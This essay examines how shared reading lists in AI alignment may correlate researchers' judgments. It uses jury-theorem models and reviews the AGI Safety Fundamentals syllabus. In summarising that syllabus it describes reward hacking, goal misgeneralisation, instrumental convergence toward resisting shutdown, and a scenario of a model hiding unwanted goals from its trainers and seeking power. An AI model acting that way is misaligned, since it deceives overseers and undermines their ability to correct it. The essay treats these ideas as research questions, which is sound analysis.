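# Shared reading lists in AI alignment and whether they make researchers' judgments correlated

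## What do newcomers to AI alignment read, and how many read the same things?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security and government policy. Much of the writing in both fields is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). People in the field argue over the exact definition of AGI, but most definitions describe an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can do.

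For most of the field's short history, universities hardly taught AI alignment. Newcomers learned it from a few blog essays and books and, from 2021, from a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which started in Cambridge and which the non-profit BlueDot Impact now runs in a much altered form. This shared start matters to outsiders who judge a danger by how many specialists think it is serious, because that number is weaker evidence if they all took the opinion from the same few dozen texts. Working out how much weaker is hard and requires records of who read what, which are patchy.

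A syllabus, or curriculum, is an ordered list of readings with exercises and discussion prompts. Core readings are the ones the organisers expect every participant to read. Optional readings, which some courses call "further reading", are listed but not required. Only the core readings are meant to be common to everyone, so they are the ones to examine when asking how many newcomers read the same things.

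### The Sequences and the books

The oldest of the shared texts are the Sequences, several hundred blog essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for many years the main organisation working on alignment. Most of the essays are about reasoning, including probability, bias and how to change one's mind. A smaller part is about AI, particularly why a very capable machine need not share human values. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around the essays, has long recommended them to newcomers. They are as long as several novels, so people who say they have read them have presumably often read only some of them.

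Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presented many of the same worries in academic form. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a machine far more capable than people would have a reason to gather resources and protect itself, almost regardless of its goal.

*Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016) gives a good idea of what a diligent newcomer read in those years. Its roughly forty entries include Tim Urban's illustrated blog post on the AI revolution for a general audience and, for a technical one, talks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, several research agendas, and papers sorted by problem. Krakovna calls *Superintelligence* "seminal". The Sequences are not on the list, and one entry describes the intelligence explosion (the idea that AI would improve itself very fast) as "overemphasized". So in 2016 a reader with a machine-learning background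 could get to the research literature without going through LessWrong, and could meet some disagreement on the way.

Three later books reached a wider public. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a more journalistic history of how machine-learning researchers ran into the problem in practice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, it will kill everyone.

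Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment researchers have read any of these. The closest thing to a count is a participant's informal 2025 poll at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with senior mentors. A significant minority of that cohort seemed to have pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which doesn't show that they read it. The books and the reading course share some readers. Most people who took the course in its early years had already read a book or a few blog posts on the subject, and in 2021 the organisers had money to send every applicant a free book.

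### How the reading course began

In 2020, the usual advice to newcomers to alignment was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum had no order, and a beginner could not easily tell a central piece from a half-formed one. Talking to researchers suited confident people and took up the researchers' time. Newcomers more or less assembled their own pictures of the field, which was slow but left room for those pictures to differ.

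A group in Cambridge met to discuss technical papers. Newcomers got lost and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, who worked for the local effective altruism group, discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a Cambridge PhD student working on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to write a syllabus, which they intended as an onboarding course for the reading group.

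The first round ran from January to March 2021 with ten participants, all leaders of AI safety groups in various countries. Ngo led a group of five, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose papers are among the core readings in the late 2021 version, led the other five. The organisers wanted to test the syllabus and prepare the participants to lead later rounds.

It then moved online because of the pandemic. Erwan opened applications for a second round in late May 2021 and expected about 50. The organisers' accounts of how many they received range from 230 to 268. They accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators, which Ngo rounded to "around 150" and 25 when announcing the next round. For seven weeks, participants read for about two hours a week and met in groups of about five for an hour and a half. About 120 of the 168 attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The median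 age among those who filled in the closing survey was 24.

In 2022 the course had 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of £440 a student. Erwan and colleagues founded BlueDot Impact the same year, and the numbers rose steeply after that. The later figures below come from BlueDot Impact's *About us*, except for the last row, which comes from the page for its most popular course, *AGI Strategy*.

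| When | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | 10 | Leaders of local groups, on the first alignment syllabus |
| Summer 2021 | 168 | The alignment syllabus, with a governance ending for some groups |
| 2022 | 342 | Offers of a place on the alignment course |
| 2023 | 900 | BlueDot's courses, now including governance and biosecurity |
| 2024 | 3,500 | BlueDot's courses |
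| December 2026 | 12,000 | Everyone BlueDot says it has trained |

(The entries for 2023 and 2024 could be new participants or running totals; the wording fits either.)

The 12,000 people in BlueDot's total did not all study alignment from one list. BlueDot also teaches AI governance and biosecurity, and people who took only the biosecurity course may never have opened an alignment paper. BlueDot Impact says most people now start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course for policy specialists, engineers and general newcomers that differs from Ngo's syllabus. The readings have also changed over time, so graduates of 2021 and 2026 studied with the same institution but did not read the same set of texts.

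Enrolment figures can also overstate how many people did the readings. In 2022 the organisers didn't know who was doing them and had only a rough idea of who came to the sessions. (Participants now tick off each reading on BlueDot's website.) But the totals leave out an unknown number of people who worked through the public syllabus alone or with friends.

### Copies and descendants

The Cambridge organisers offered their materials and how-to guides to anyone who wanted to run the course locally, and many groups did. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week course run by a student group, keeps the name BlueDot used for years and a recognisable order of topics. Participants begin with machine learning and the road to AGI, then study outer alignment (whether the goal that designers specify is the one they want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system adopts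 that goal), followed by threat models, technical proposals and governance. The contents are newer, with sessions on AI control (methods for using a system safely even if it is misaligned) and US export controls. The group sets no work outside the weekly meetings, so its participants presumably read much less than Ngo's did.

The French adaptation of the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus departs further from the original. Teachers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris based ten two-hour sessions for master's students on the syllabus. The course became an accredited seminar there and at ENS Paris-Saclay, and its teachers began turning it into a textbook, whose successor is the *AI Safety Atlas*. They say they drew only loosely on the original syllabus. BlueDot's interpretability readings in turn include a piece by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads the Atlas project's scientific direction.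 Students in Paris and students on a BlueDot course can therefore read the same author even though their courses look separate.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has its own textbook and course, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which draws on engineering and economics.

The course also spread because gatekeepers came to expect it. MATS told prospective applicants for winter 2023–24 that the ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the alignment course, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The previous summer it had gone further and assigned a follow-on course, Alignment 201, to all 69 of its incoming scholars. But a syllabus is an imperfect record of what people read. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that around 25% of the scholars attended none of the four discussion meetings and only around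 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some told their scholars to give Alignment 201 a lower priority. MATS dropped the course for the next cohort and held discussions of AI safety strategy instead.

Employers still like the courses. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, surveyed 38 people who run organisations in the field. Its *Survey results* reports that BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes they recommended for building skills. Several thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough background in AI for a talented applicant, though 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* makes an exception for jobs in technical research. So the pressure to take the course is probably strongest for people who will not do alignment research themselves.

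The reading that newcomers find outside courses has changed almost completely. Nine of the pieces in 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* date from 2024 or 2025, and the list includes none of the books described above. The two older pieces, Joe Carlsmith's paper on whether AI systems would seek power and Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, were also sources for Ngo's 2021 syllabus. Someone who entered the field in 2012 through the Sequences and someone who entered last year through this list might have no starting texts in common. If shared reading does make people's judgments correlated, the correlation should be stronger among people who entered at about the same time than across the whole field.

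### How much of the field took the course?

The number of graduates can only be compared with rough estimates of the field's size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated the full-time equivalents at each known organisation, which came to about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. McAleese's figure for 2022 was 400.

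Commenters pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the method misses people in universities and companies who do the work without using the label, that many Chinese groups were absent, and that the estimate of 10 people for the Center should have been nearer 18. A member of a Cambridge centre counted as having 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a similar total, over a thousand by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. BlueDot Impact gives a total of "a few thousand" on its front page but doesn't explain how it got that number. If McAleese's growth rates held for another year, the total would be about 1,400 in late 2026.

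On that figure, BlueDot has trained between eight and nine people for every person working in the field. Most graduates must therefore be doing something else, and the ratio doesn't show how many people in the field are graduates. BlueDot's own statements about what its graduates go on to do are hard to reconcile. On the page for its alignment course, *Technical AI Safety*, it says that "100s" of alumni now work on making AI go well. On its front page, it says that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 12,000 is 3,000, about twice the size of the whole field on the estimate above. Perhaps the 25% describes only recent graduates, or the roles include many that McAleese would leave out, so "hundreds" is the safer number.

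BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports the most careful follow-up, which covers the 342 people offered places on the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot staff first used application forms and CVs to judge who had already been working on AI safety, and counted 18 people, or 5%. They then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs that any of the 342 were now doing work motivated by AI safety, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time, which BlueDot reports as 37% (123 out of 342 is nearer 36%).

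The denominator is strict because it includes people who dropped out, but the numerator is looser. The people who ran the course decided who qualified, and "signs of AI safety-motivated work" could cover many activities. Of the 105 who had moved into the field since applying, 85 had said on their forms that they wanted to work in it. The other 20 had different career plans or none, and BlueDot Impact believes, based on the survey answers and the old career plans, that most of them would not be in the field without the course. BlueDot does not compare participants with the 108 applicants who did not get a place, which would be the obvious test, and the field was growing fast in those years anyway. So although the 37% is decent evidence of where the graduates went, it is weak evidence that they went there because of the course.

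Whatever led them into the field, about 123 people working in it in early 2024 had gone through the same syllabus in the same year, assuming they did the reading. That is about one in nine of McAleese's count of 1,100, though this is only approximate because the two counts define working on AI safety differently. Including graduates from other years and people who used the public syllabus on their own would raise the fraction.

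Nobody appears to have published the share of working alignment researchers who took the course. MATS came close when it asked roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme which courses and research programmes they had done, but applicants are not working researchers. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, a fault in the form also swapped the panels for the two answers, so the details are unreliable for anyone who had not ticked both.

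MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference ordering. According to the same analysis, mentors later ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by that score as candidates for their projects, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of types of earlier AI safety involvement an applicant ticked predicted almost nothing. Applicants whose rankings are closer to the reference seem to get further, whatever courses they have taken. Some of the similarity among researchers could therefore come from this selection rather than from a reading list.

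My own arithmetic would be no substitute for a survey, but the dates do set some limits.

If McAleese's two estimates are comparable, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025 had joined since 2022, when the course was already running and easy to find. A sizeable minority of the field has probably taken the course, and a majority is possible. The rest joined before the course began or soon after, and they include people who wrote its readings. Any views they share did not come from Ngo's syllabus. If they have a common source, it is more likely to be the Sequences or Bostrom, but there are no records of who has read those.

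## How can a shared reading list make people's judgments correlated?

The worry that alignment researchers read too many of the same things goes back at least to about 2020, when a writer using the name KR posted a short essay about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. KR noticed that people in AI safety often thought outsiders weren't worth talking to until they understood the basic premises, which meant roughly all of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's writing. The impatience was understandable, since people tire of repeatedly explaining why you can't just unplug the machine. But if newcomers must more or less accept a set of texts before anyone listens to them, the field becomes more uniform than necessary, and its members are more likely to make the same mistakes.

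The essay gives one example of a mistake that may have survived in this way. Ben Garfinkel had argued that the classic case for a sudden leap in AI conflated a leap to AGI with a leap from AGI to something far more capable, and so made a catastrophic leap look more likely than it should. KR expected that many more such assumptions had gone unnoticed. This is a guess, and the essay gives no evidence that shared reading kept people from noticing this one. KR also raised the objection that biologists rightly ignore people who quote Lamarck, and answered that AI safety is much younger than biology and has far fewer facts to test its ideas against.

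In the eight comments that followed, one commenter thought that most active researchers knew Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's views but agreed with only parts of them, and named Russell, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Five of the comments came from Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, who had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*. Irving had known about MIRI but disliked its approach, and so doubted that the field was "as much a monoculture as you suggest". KR replied that people like Irving seemed "pretty rare", but admitted this was only an impression. Irving answered that part of the job was to make more of them, and pointed to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which argues for bringing in people who study human psychology.

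Irving's career shows that someone could become a senior researcher without starting from the book, but it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Irving began thinking about the subject in detail while starting to work with others in the field, learned "a ton" from them, and did not hold views for long before having talked for months with Christiano, who knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments well. Even if most researchers agree with only parts of Bostrom, their judgments may still be correlated if they all agree with the same parts.

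### How two people who never meet can err together

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the clearest account of how people's judgments can become correlated. They distinguish influence from correlation, which people tend to confuse. One person's opinion may influence another's, as when one juror persuades another. Two opinions are correlated if learning one tells you something about the other, which can happen even when neither person has influenced the other.

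Their example of correlation without influence is a trial in which the weather affects the jurors. On sunny days every juror sees more good in the defendant and leans towards "innocent". Suppose you already know that the defendant is innocent, and you hear that the first juror thinks so too. You have learned nothing about the defendant, but it is now a bit more likely that the sun is out, and therefore that the second juror also says "innocent". The weather is a common cause of the two opinions. A shared syllabus can likewise correlate the opinions of a student in Boston and another in Paris who have never heard of each other.

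Correlation between people's judgments is a problem only if some of it remains once you hold the truth fixed. Competent jurors, for example, tend to agree because whether the defendant did it is a common cause of their opinions. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for trusting large groups, assumes that votes are independent once the truth is held fixed. If that is so, and each voter is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this independence rarely holds in practice.

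Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe a case that resembles a course more closely than the weather does. A crime leaves traces, such as fingerprints or witness reports, and the jurors see only those traces. Adding more jurors doesn't give them any more evidence. Similarly, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a team of doctors judging whether a woman is pregnant from a test that has given a rare false negative. Every competent doctor will get it wrong. Another doctor reading the same strip would not help, but a second test probably would.

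Common causes don't make people identical. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if no one's opinion affects anyone else's, the opinions are independent once you hold all the common causes fixed. Two graduates of one course still differ in their earlier training, their temperament and how well they slept. In a large group those private differences mostly cancel out and the contribution of the course does not. (Alignment researchers also talk to each other constantly, which the proof leaves out. Talk can spread an error, or it can be how somebody finally catches it.)

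Readers of a shared list may form similar opinions even if they take different things from it. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how similar two judges' opinions will be, based on five factors that include how many cues the judges have, how much weight each judge gives to each cue, and how strongly the cues are correlated with one another. The correlation among the cues is central. If all the cues point the same way, it hardly matters which of them a judge relies on. So when the texts on a syllabus share an outlook, a student who remembers only the third week and a student who remembers only the sixth may still end up with much the same opinion.

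### What readers come away with in common

A reading list can give its readers common evidence, common premises, a common framing and common gaps. These do different amounts of harm.

Shared evidence is the least harmful source of correlation. If a hundred people read about the same well-run experiment, they will agree more, but each of them is also more likely to be right, because the experiment's result depends on how the world is. The main danger is that an outsider will count the hundred readers as a hundred experiments. Shared evidence becomes more harmful when someone selects it badly. If a course assigned six reports of AI systems misbehaving and none of systems doing what people asked, every report could be accurate and every student could still overestimate how common misbehaviour is.

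When an argument assumes a false premise, it makes all its readers less accurate in the same direction. They are also unlikely to notice the error, since people studying an argument usually ask whether its conclusion follows from its premises. An outside observer can't tell from the readers' agreement alone whether good evidence led them to the truth or a false premise led them away from it.

People who share a premise sometimes reach different conclusions, which makes the premise even harder to spot. Imagine a group of students who estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying two probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous goal, and that it escapes human control if it does. Their course has taught them all to put the first at 50%, when the right figure is 10%. They judge the second for themselves, and their answers range from 2% to 90%, so their estimates of the overall risk range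 from 1% to 45%. The students would probably say they disagree about everything, but every estimate is five times what it would be with the right first figure. So the commenter's point that researchers accept only parts of Bostrom is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they share his conclusions, but it doesn't show how many premises they share.

A framing is the choice of questions, categories and vocabulary in which someone first meets a problem, and it may contain no false claim. KR suspected that people whose first exposure to the subject involved "foom", slang for an intelligence explosion, would go on to think differently from people who had never heard the word, even if they rejected the idea. The division into outer and inner alignment, which still organises several introductory courses, can be sensible but lead students to sort every new problem into one category or the other, when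 some problems might have little to do with a system's goal.

Irving's experience suggests that people can change how they frame alignment and keep many of the same conclusions, though it is only one person's experience. Irving came from numerical computing, where answers are nearly always slightly wrong and much of the work is keeping small errors from growing, and so thought about alignment in terms of finite errors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not framed their ideas that way, but Irving found many of them easy to repair so that they worked in the new setting, and disagreed with some of the recent criticism of the classic arguments.

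Members of a group who have all read the same things will find it hard to discover what they've missed by talking to each other, because none of them knows the missing material well enough to bring it up. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, aligning advanced AI with human values depends on open questions about human reasoning, emotion and bias that only experiments on people can settle. Graduates of a course made up of machine-learning papers and philosophy could disagree strongly about training methods but never ask whether the people supplying the training data give reliable answers, which a psychologist might ask right away.

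### How many independent judges is a group worth?

A simple model shows how much a shared error can matter. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured the real values for any alignment course.

Suppose 100 people each estimate some quantity, such as the number of years until a given event, and that each person's answer has three parts:

judgment = truth + syllabus error + personal error

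The syllabus error is the same for everyone who used that syllabus. It is as likely to be too high as too low, and its variance (the average of its square) is 1. Each person also has a personal error, which is independent of everything else and has a variance of 4. Variances of independent errors add, so one person's total error has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Two people who used the same syllabus share only the syllabus error, so the correlation between their total errors is 1/5, or 0.2.

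Averaging all 100 answers largely cancels the personal errors, reducing their variance to 4/100 = 0.04. The syllabus error is the same in every answer, so its variance stays at 1, and the variance of the average is 1.04. The average of *n* fully independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have a variance of 5/*n*, which equals 1.04 when *n* is about 4.8. This is the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as that of the 100 people in the group.

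The same answer comes from a general formula, in which *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 100/20.8, or 4.8 again. As the group grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, which here is 5, so even a million graduates of the course would count as no more than five independent people. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for information sources in general and found them "remarkably low".

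Splitting the group among several syllabi helps a lot if the syllabi are really different. In the third row of the table below, half of each syllabus's error variance comes from an error shared by all four, and half is specific to that syllabus.

| How the 100 people learned | Variance of their average | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| One syllabus | 1 + 4/100 = 1.04 | 5/1.04 = 4.8 |
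| Four independent syllabi, 25 people each | 1/4 + 4/100 = 0.29 | 5/0.29 = 17.2 |
| Four syllabi that share half their error variance | 0.5 + 0.5/4 + 4/100 = 0.665 | 5/0.665 = 7.5 |

The overlap removes more than half of the gain the extra syllabi could have brought. Writing even more syllabi would help little. If each of the 100 people had a personal syllabus, but all the syllabi still shared that half, the effective number would rise only to 9.2. The courses descended from Ngo's syllabus are presumably closer to the overlapping case than to the independent one, though nobody knows what fraction of their errors they share.

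In this model, adding one outsider helps a surprising amount. Suppose one person joins the 100 who used the same syllabus, and this person's errors are just as large as theirs but unrelated to them. If all 101 opinions get equal weight, the average improves as much as it would from adding another 100 people who used the syllabus. Giving the outsider's opinion about 17% of the total weight, which is the best choice with these numbers, raises the effective number of judges from 4.8 to 5.8.

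The 100 people couldn't discover their shared error by comparing answers. It shifts every answer by the same amount, so the spread of the answers reflects only the personal errors. With a variance of 4, that spread would look like healthy disagreement.

The model also leaves out how the syllabus changed each participant's accuracy. Suppose that before the course each person's error had a variance of 9, none of it shared. The course reduced that variance to 5, so every participant became a better judge. But the average of 100 untaught people's judgments would have had an error variance of only 0.09, against 1.04 after the course, so the course made the group's average much less accurate. This assumes that untaught people have no errors in common, which is hard to believe because they have all seen the same films about dangerous AI.

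Researchers have recently applied the formula to panels of AI models, whose mistakes are easier to count than people's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and scored their answers against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

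Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five smaller models by prompting each model in two ways. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, almost the same as in the invented example, and the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The wider panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three best models, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%, so extra independence can help less than extra skill. These results don't measure the correlation among alignment researchers, who may be more or less alike than language models are.

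### When the question is yes or no

The effective number measures how precise an average is. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, and a second invented example shows why.

Suppose a course teaches a premise that has a 70% chance of being true, and its graduates answer a yes-or-no question that depends on it. If the premise is true, each graduate has an 80% chance of answering correctly. If it is false, each has a 30% chance, because a few people will doubt the premise or reach the right answer by luck. Their answers are independent once we fix whether the premise is true. A single graduate is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

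If 101 of these graduates vote, about 80% of them will be right if the premise is true, but only about 30% if it is false. The majority is therefore practically certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it is right about 70% of the time, which is the chance that the premise is true. A majority of 101 independent judges, each right 65% of the time, would be right about 99.9% of the time. By the formula for averages, the graduates are equivalent to about four independent judges, but a majority of just three such judges would be right more often than the graduates' majority, about 72% of the time.

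Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a general version of this result. They call a problem easy if the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they do the opposite. In their theorem, as a group grows, its majority's chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy, rather than certainty. They defend the assumption that most problems are easy by arguing that a person who was usually wrong on yes-or-no questions would notice and could start giving the opposite answer. This defence works only if people learn whether their past answers were right, and someone judging what a future AI system will do may not learn that for years, if ever.

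Their theorem also requires easy problems to help people exactly as much as hard ones mislead them. They warn that without this balance, a larger crowd can be less wise even when most problems are easy. The 80% and 30% in the example lack this balance. A panel of nine graduates would be right 71.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 101, because a small panel still has some chance of being right by luck when the premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a line of research on such results, in which the best group may be quite small or a very large one can still be wrong.

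An onlooker could not easily tell from the size of the majority whether it was right. The 101 graduates split about 81 to 20 in favour of the right answer when the premise is true, and about 71 to 30 in favour of the wrong one when it is false.

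## What premises did the best-known syllabus carry?

Two versions of the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus show what its early graduates read in common. Ngo published one in late 2021, for the round that began in January 2022, and revised it during 2022. The 2023 course then replaced it. Both versions have seven weeks of reading, with an optional introduction to machine learning beforehand and a project afterwards. Roughly the first half covers reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half covers proposed technical solutions.

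The list from the end of 2022 has 37 core readings, up from 28 in 2021, but it opens with nearly the same argument. Nine of the twelve core texts from the first three weeks of the 2021 list were still core. The other three became optional, and newer texts on much the same ideas replaced them.

### From scaled-up machine learning to AGI

Both lists begin with MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), in which Nate Soares sets out the premises behind the institute's work. He claims that people have a general ability to solve problems, that machines could have far more of it, that such machines would shape the future, and that the results would not be good by default. After each claim, he gives one or more opposing views and a short reply. Participants therefore met objections in their first reading, but only as presented by Soares, who rejected them.

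Some of the replies are stronger than others. One opposing view, which Soares attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, so there is no generality for a computer to acquire. Soares answers that people master subjects their ancestors never encountered. Another opposing view is that intelligence is too complicated for anyone to program for centuries. Soares replies that the human genus is only 2.8 million years old, which gave evolution little time to add anything very complex. That argument is reasonable, but it covers only what separates people from other apes. Soares relies mostly on the recent pace of AI research when discussing how long it would take to build a simpler animal's mind.

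The later weeks depend on an assumption in the fourth reply, which answers the objection that a smarter AI would understand human values better and so act on them. Soares fairly responds that a machine could understand what people want without being motivated by it. But Soares explains this by describing a machine in which one part predicts how the universe would look after each possible action and another part picks the outcome it ranks highest. Some AI systems work like that, but Soares doesn't argue that every highly intelligent one must.

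The other readings for week 1 argue that machine learning is heading towards AGI. Rich Sutton, an AI pioneer, concludes from seventy years of research that general methods which exploit computing power work best in the long run. Ngo adds in the notes for the week that such methods need less human design, so people might build an AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks. In a short piece on the 2022 list, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that larger systems develop new behaviours that are hard to predict. Karnofsky summarises an estimate of the computing power needed to train a network as large as a human brain to do highly important work. According to the estimate, which is very uncertain, this will probably be feasible within four decades.

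Ngo warned participants not to spend too much of the discussion on that forecast, because most of the course doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But most of the later readings are about neural networks trained by something like the methods of 2021, so they would be less relevant to an AGI built in another way.

### How a trained system could acquire the wrong goal

Week 2 is about training. In reinforcement learning, a formula called a reward function scores what an AI system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward misspecification, or outer misalignment, means that the scores favour something the designers didn't want. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, retells a well-known case in which people scored a system on grabbing a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing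 and earned high scores.

Goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, can happen even when the reward function is right. A system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training, and pursues it when circumstances change. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose paper is core reading in the 2022 list, trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. Ngo compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring directly about things that used to correlate with doing so.

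Experiments in the readings show that both failures can happen. But the experiments were small, and Ngo calls the examples of misspecification "toy examples". The claim that more capable systems will fail in the same way, with far worse results, is a prediction.

The remaining idea from week 2 is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a machine reason to gather resources and protect itself. A machine whose goal was to cure cancer and one whose goal was to collect stamps would both do better if nobody could switch them off. The assigned chapter of *Superintelligence* adds three more things a machine would have reason to do: keep its present goals, become smarter and improve its technology. The argument doesn't depend on experiments, but it applies only to a system that has goals and plans far enough ahead for power to be useful. One discussion prompt,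 on this condition, was whether a "myopic" AGI, which cares only about the near future, would still behave this way. Another was whether Bostrom had missed any convergent goals.

In the 2022 list, Ngo's paper combines these ideas into one scenario, in which a single large network learns from huge amounts of data and from rewards on a wide range of computer tasks until it matches people at most of them. At first it picks up a mixture of goals that were correlated with reward. Some, such as honesty, are goals the designers wanted. Others, such as giving answers that sound plausible, come from the way people check its work, and still others, such as making money, are useful in almost any setting. Once the network understands how it is being trained, it learns to score well while hiding the unwanted goals. Later it becomes too capable for people to supervise, and its goals lead it to seek power.

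Ngo hedges many of these steps with "plausibly" or "I expect". Ngo gives the plainest warning in the paper's first section, conceding that doubt about such strong claims is reasonable because no data bear directly on AGI. The syllabus left that section out, assigning only sections 2, 3 and 4.

### Would an AGI have goals at all?

This story assumes that a capable AI system will be goal-directed. Ngo distinguishes two ways a trained system might choose what to do. It follows heuristics if it responds to a situation without representing what its action will lead to. It pursues goals if it represents the possible outcomes of its actions and chooses actions by how much it values those outcomes.

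An earlier version of the syllabus gave the question more space, judging by the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which was adapted from it. The required readings for week 2 included a post by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah on whether people would build goal-directed agents. Shah thought they probably would by default, because the things people want from AI are easy to express as goals, but did not think it inevitable. A system might instead carry out one day's instructions at a time without planning further, or it might imitate a person. Humans are intelligent and have goals, but Shah regarded them as close to a single example, and one produced by evolution. Shah wanted researchers to look for ways to get the same abilities without the goals, and followed the post with *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019).

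The adaptation's optional readings included two more challenges. One was a summary of Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which suggests that AI could reach superhuman performance through systems developed for particular tasks. The other was a critique of the argument that any agent whose choices are consistent must be pursuing a goal.

In the late 2021 version, Ngo moved Shah's post from the core readings to the optional ones. A former participant commented under the announcement that they hadn't found the post very convincing and didn't mind losing it, but that all the remaining core readings for the week assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had assumed this too before taking the course. They had reasoned that because training an AI system involves an objective function, a superintelligence would reshape the world to satisfy it. Tim Urban's and Yudkowsky's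 popular introductions seemed to them to make the same assumption. The participant realised that this wasn't a logical necessity only during the course, when they read the section on goals and agency in Ngo's essay *AGI safety from first principles*.

Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question, but was not entirely happy with any existing text on it. Ngo first suggested the same essay, then decided that Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI covered the question better and made two sections of it the week's last core reading. Carlsmith examines what it would mean for a system to be goal-directed in a worrying way, and gives reasons to expect such systems.

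Ngo deserves credit for changing a core reading in response to one comment. The exchange also shows how easily a premise can go unnoticed. Ngo had removed one reading, and the others still assumed that an AGI must have goals, with nothing to draw attention to the assumption. Nobody had decided to teach it. We can't know from one person's recollection how many other participants made the same inference, but it is an easy one to make, and this participant had thought about the subject enough to join the course's first round.

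The repair lasted about a year. By the end of 2022, Carlsmith's report was optional, and Shah's post, the summary of Drexler and the critique of the consistency argument had been dropped. Participants were still assigned parts of Ngo's essay, but not the section on goals and agency.

That left Ngo's new paper as the main core reading on the question. Ngo thinks most existing systems probably follow heuristics, and expects more capable ones to rely increasingly on goals. Ngo's reason is that it is hard to imagine systems carrying out sophisticated strategies in the real world without in some sense "knowing what they're aiming for". Ngo openly presents this as an intuition. It may well be right, but much of the rest of the argument depends on it.

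### How things go wrong, and the proposed response

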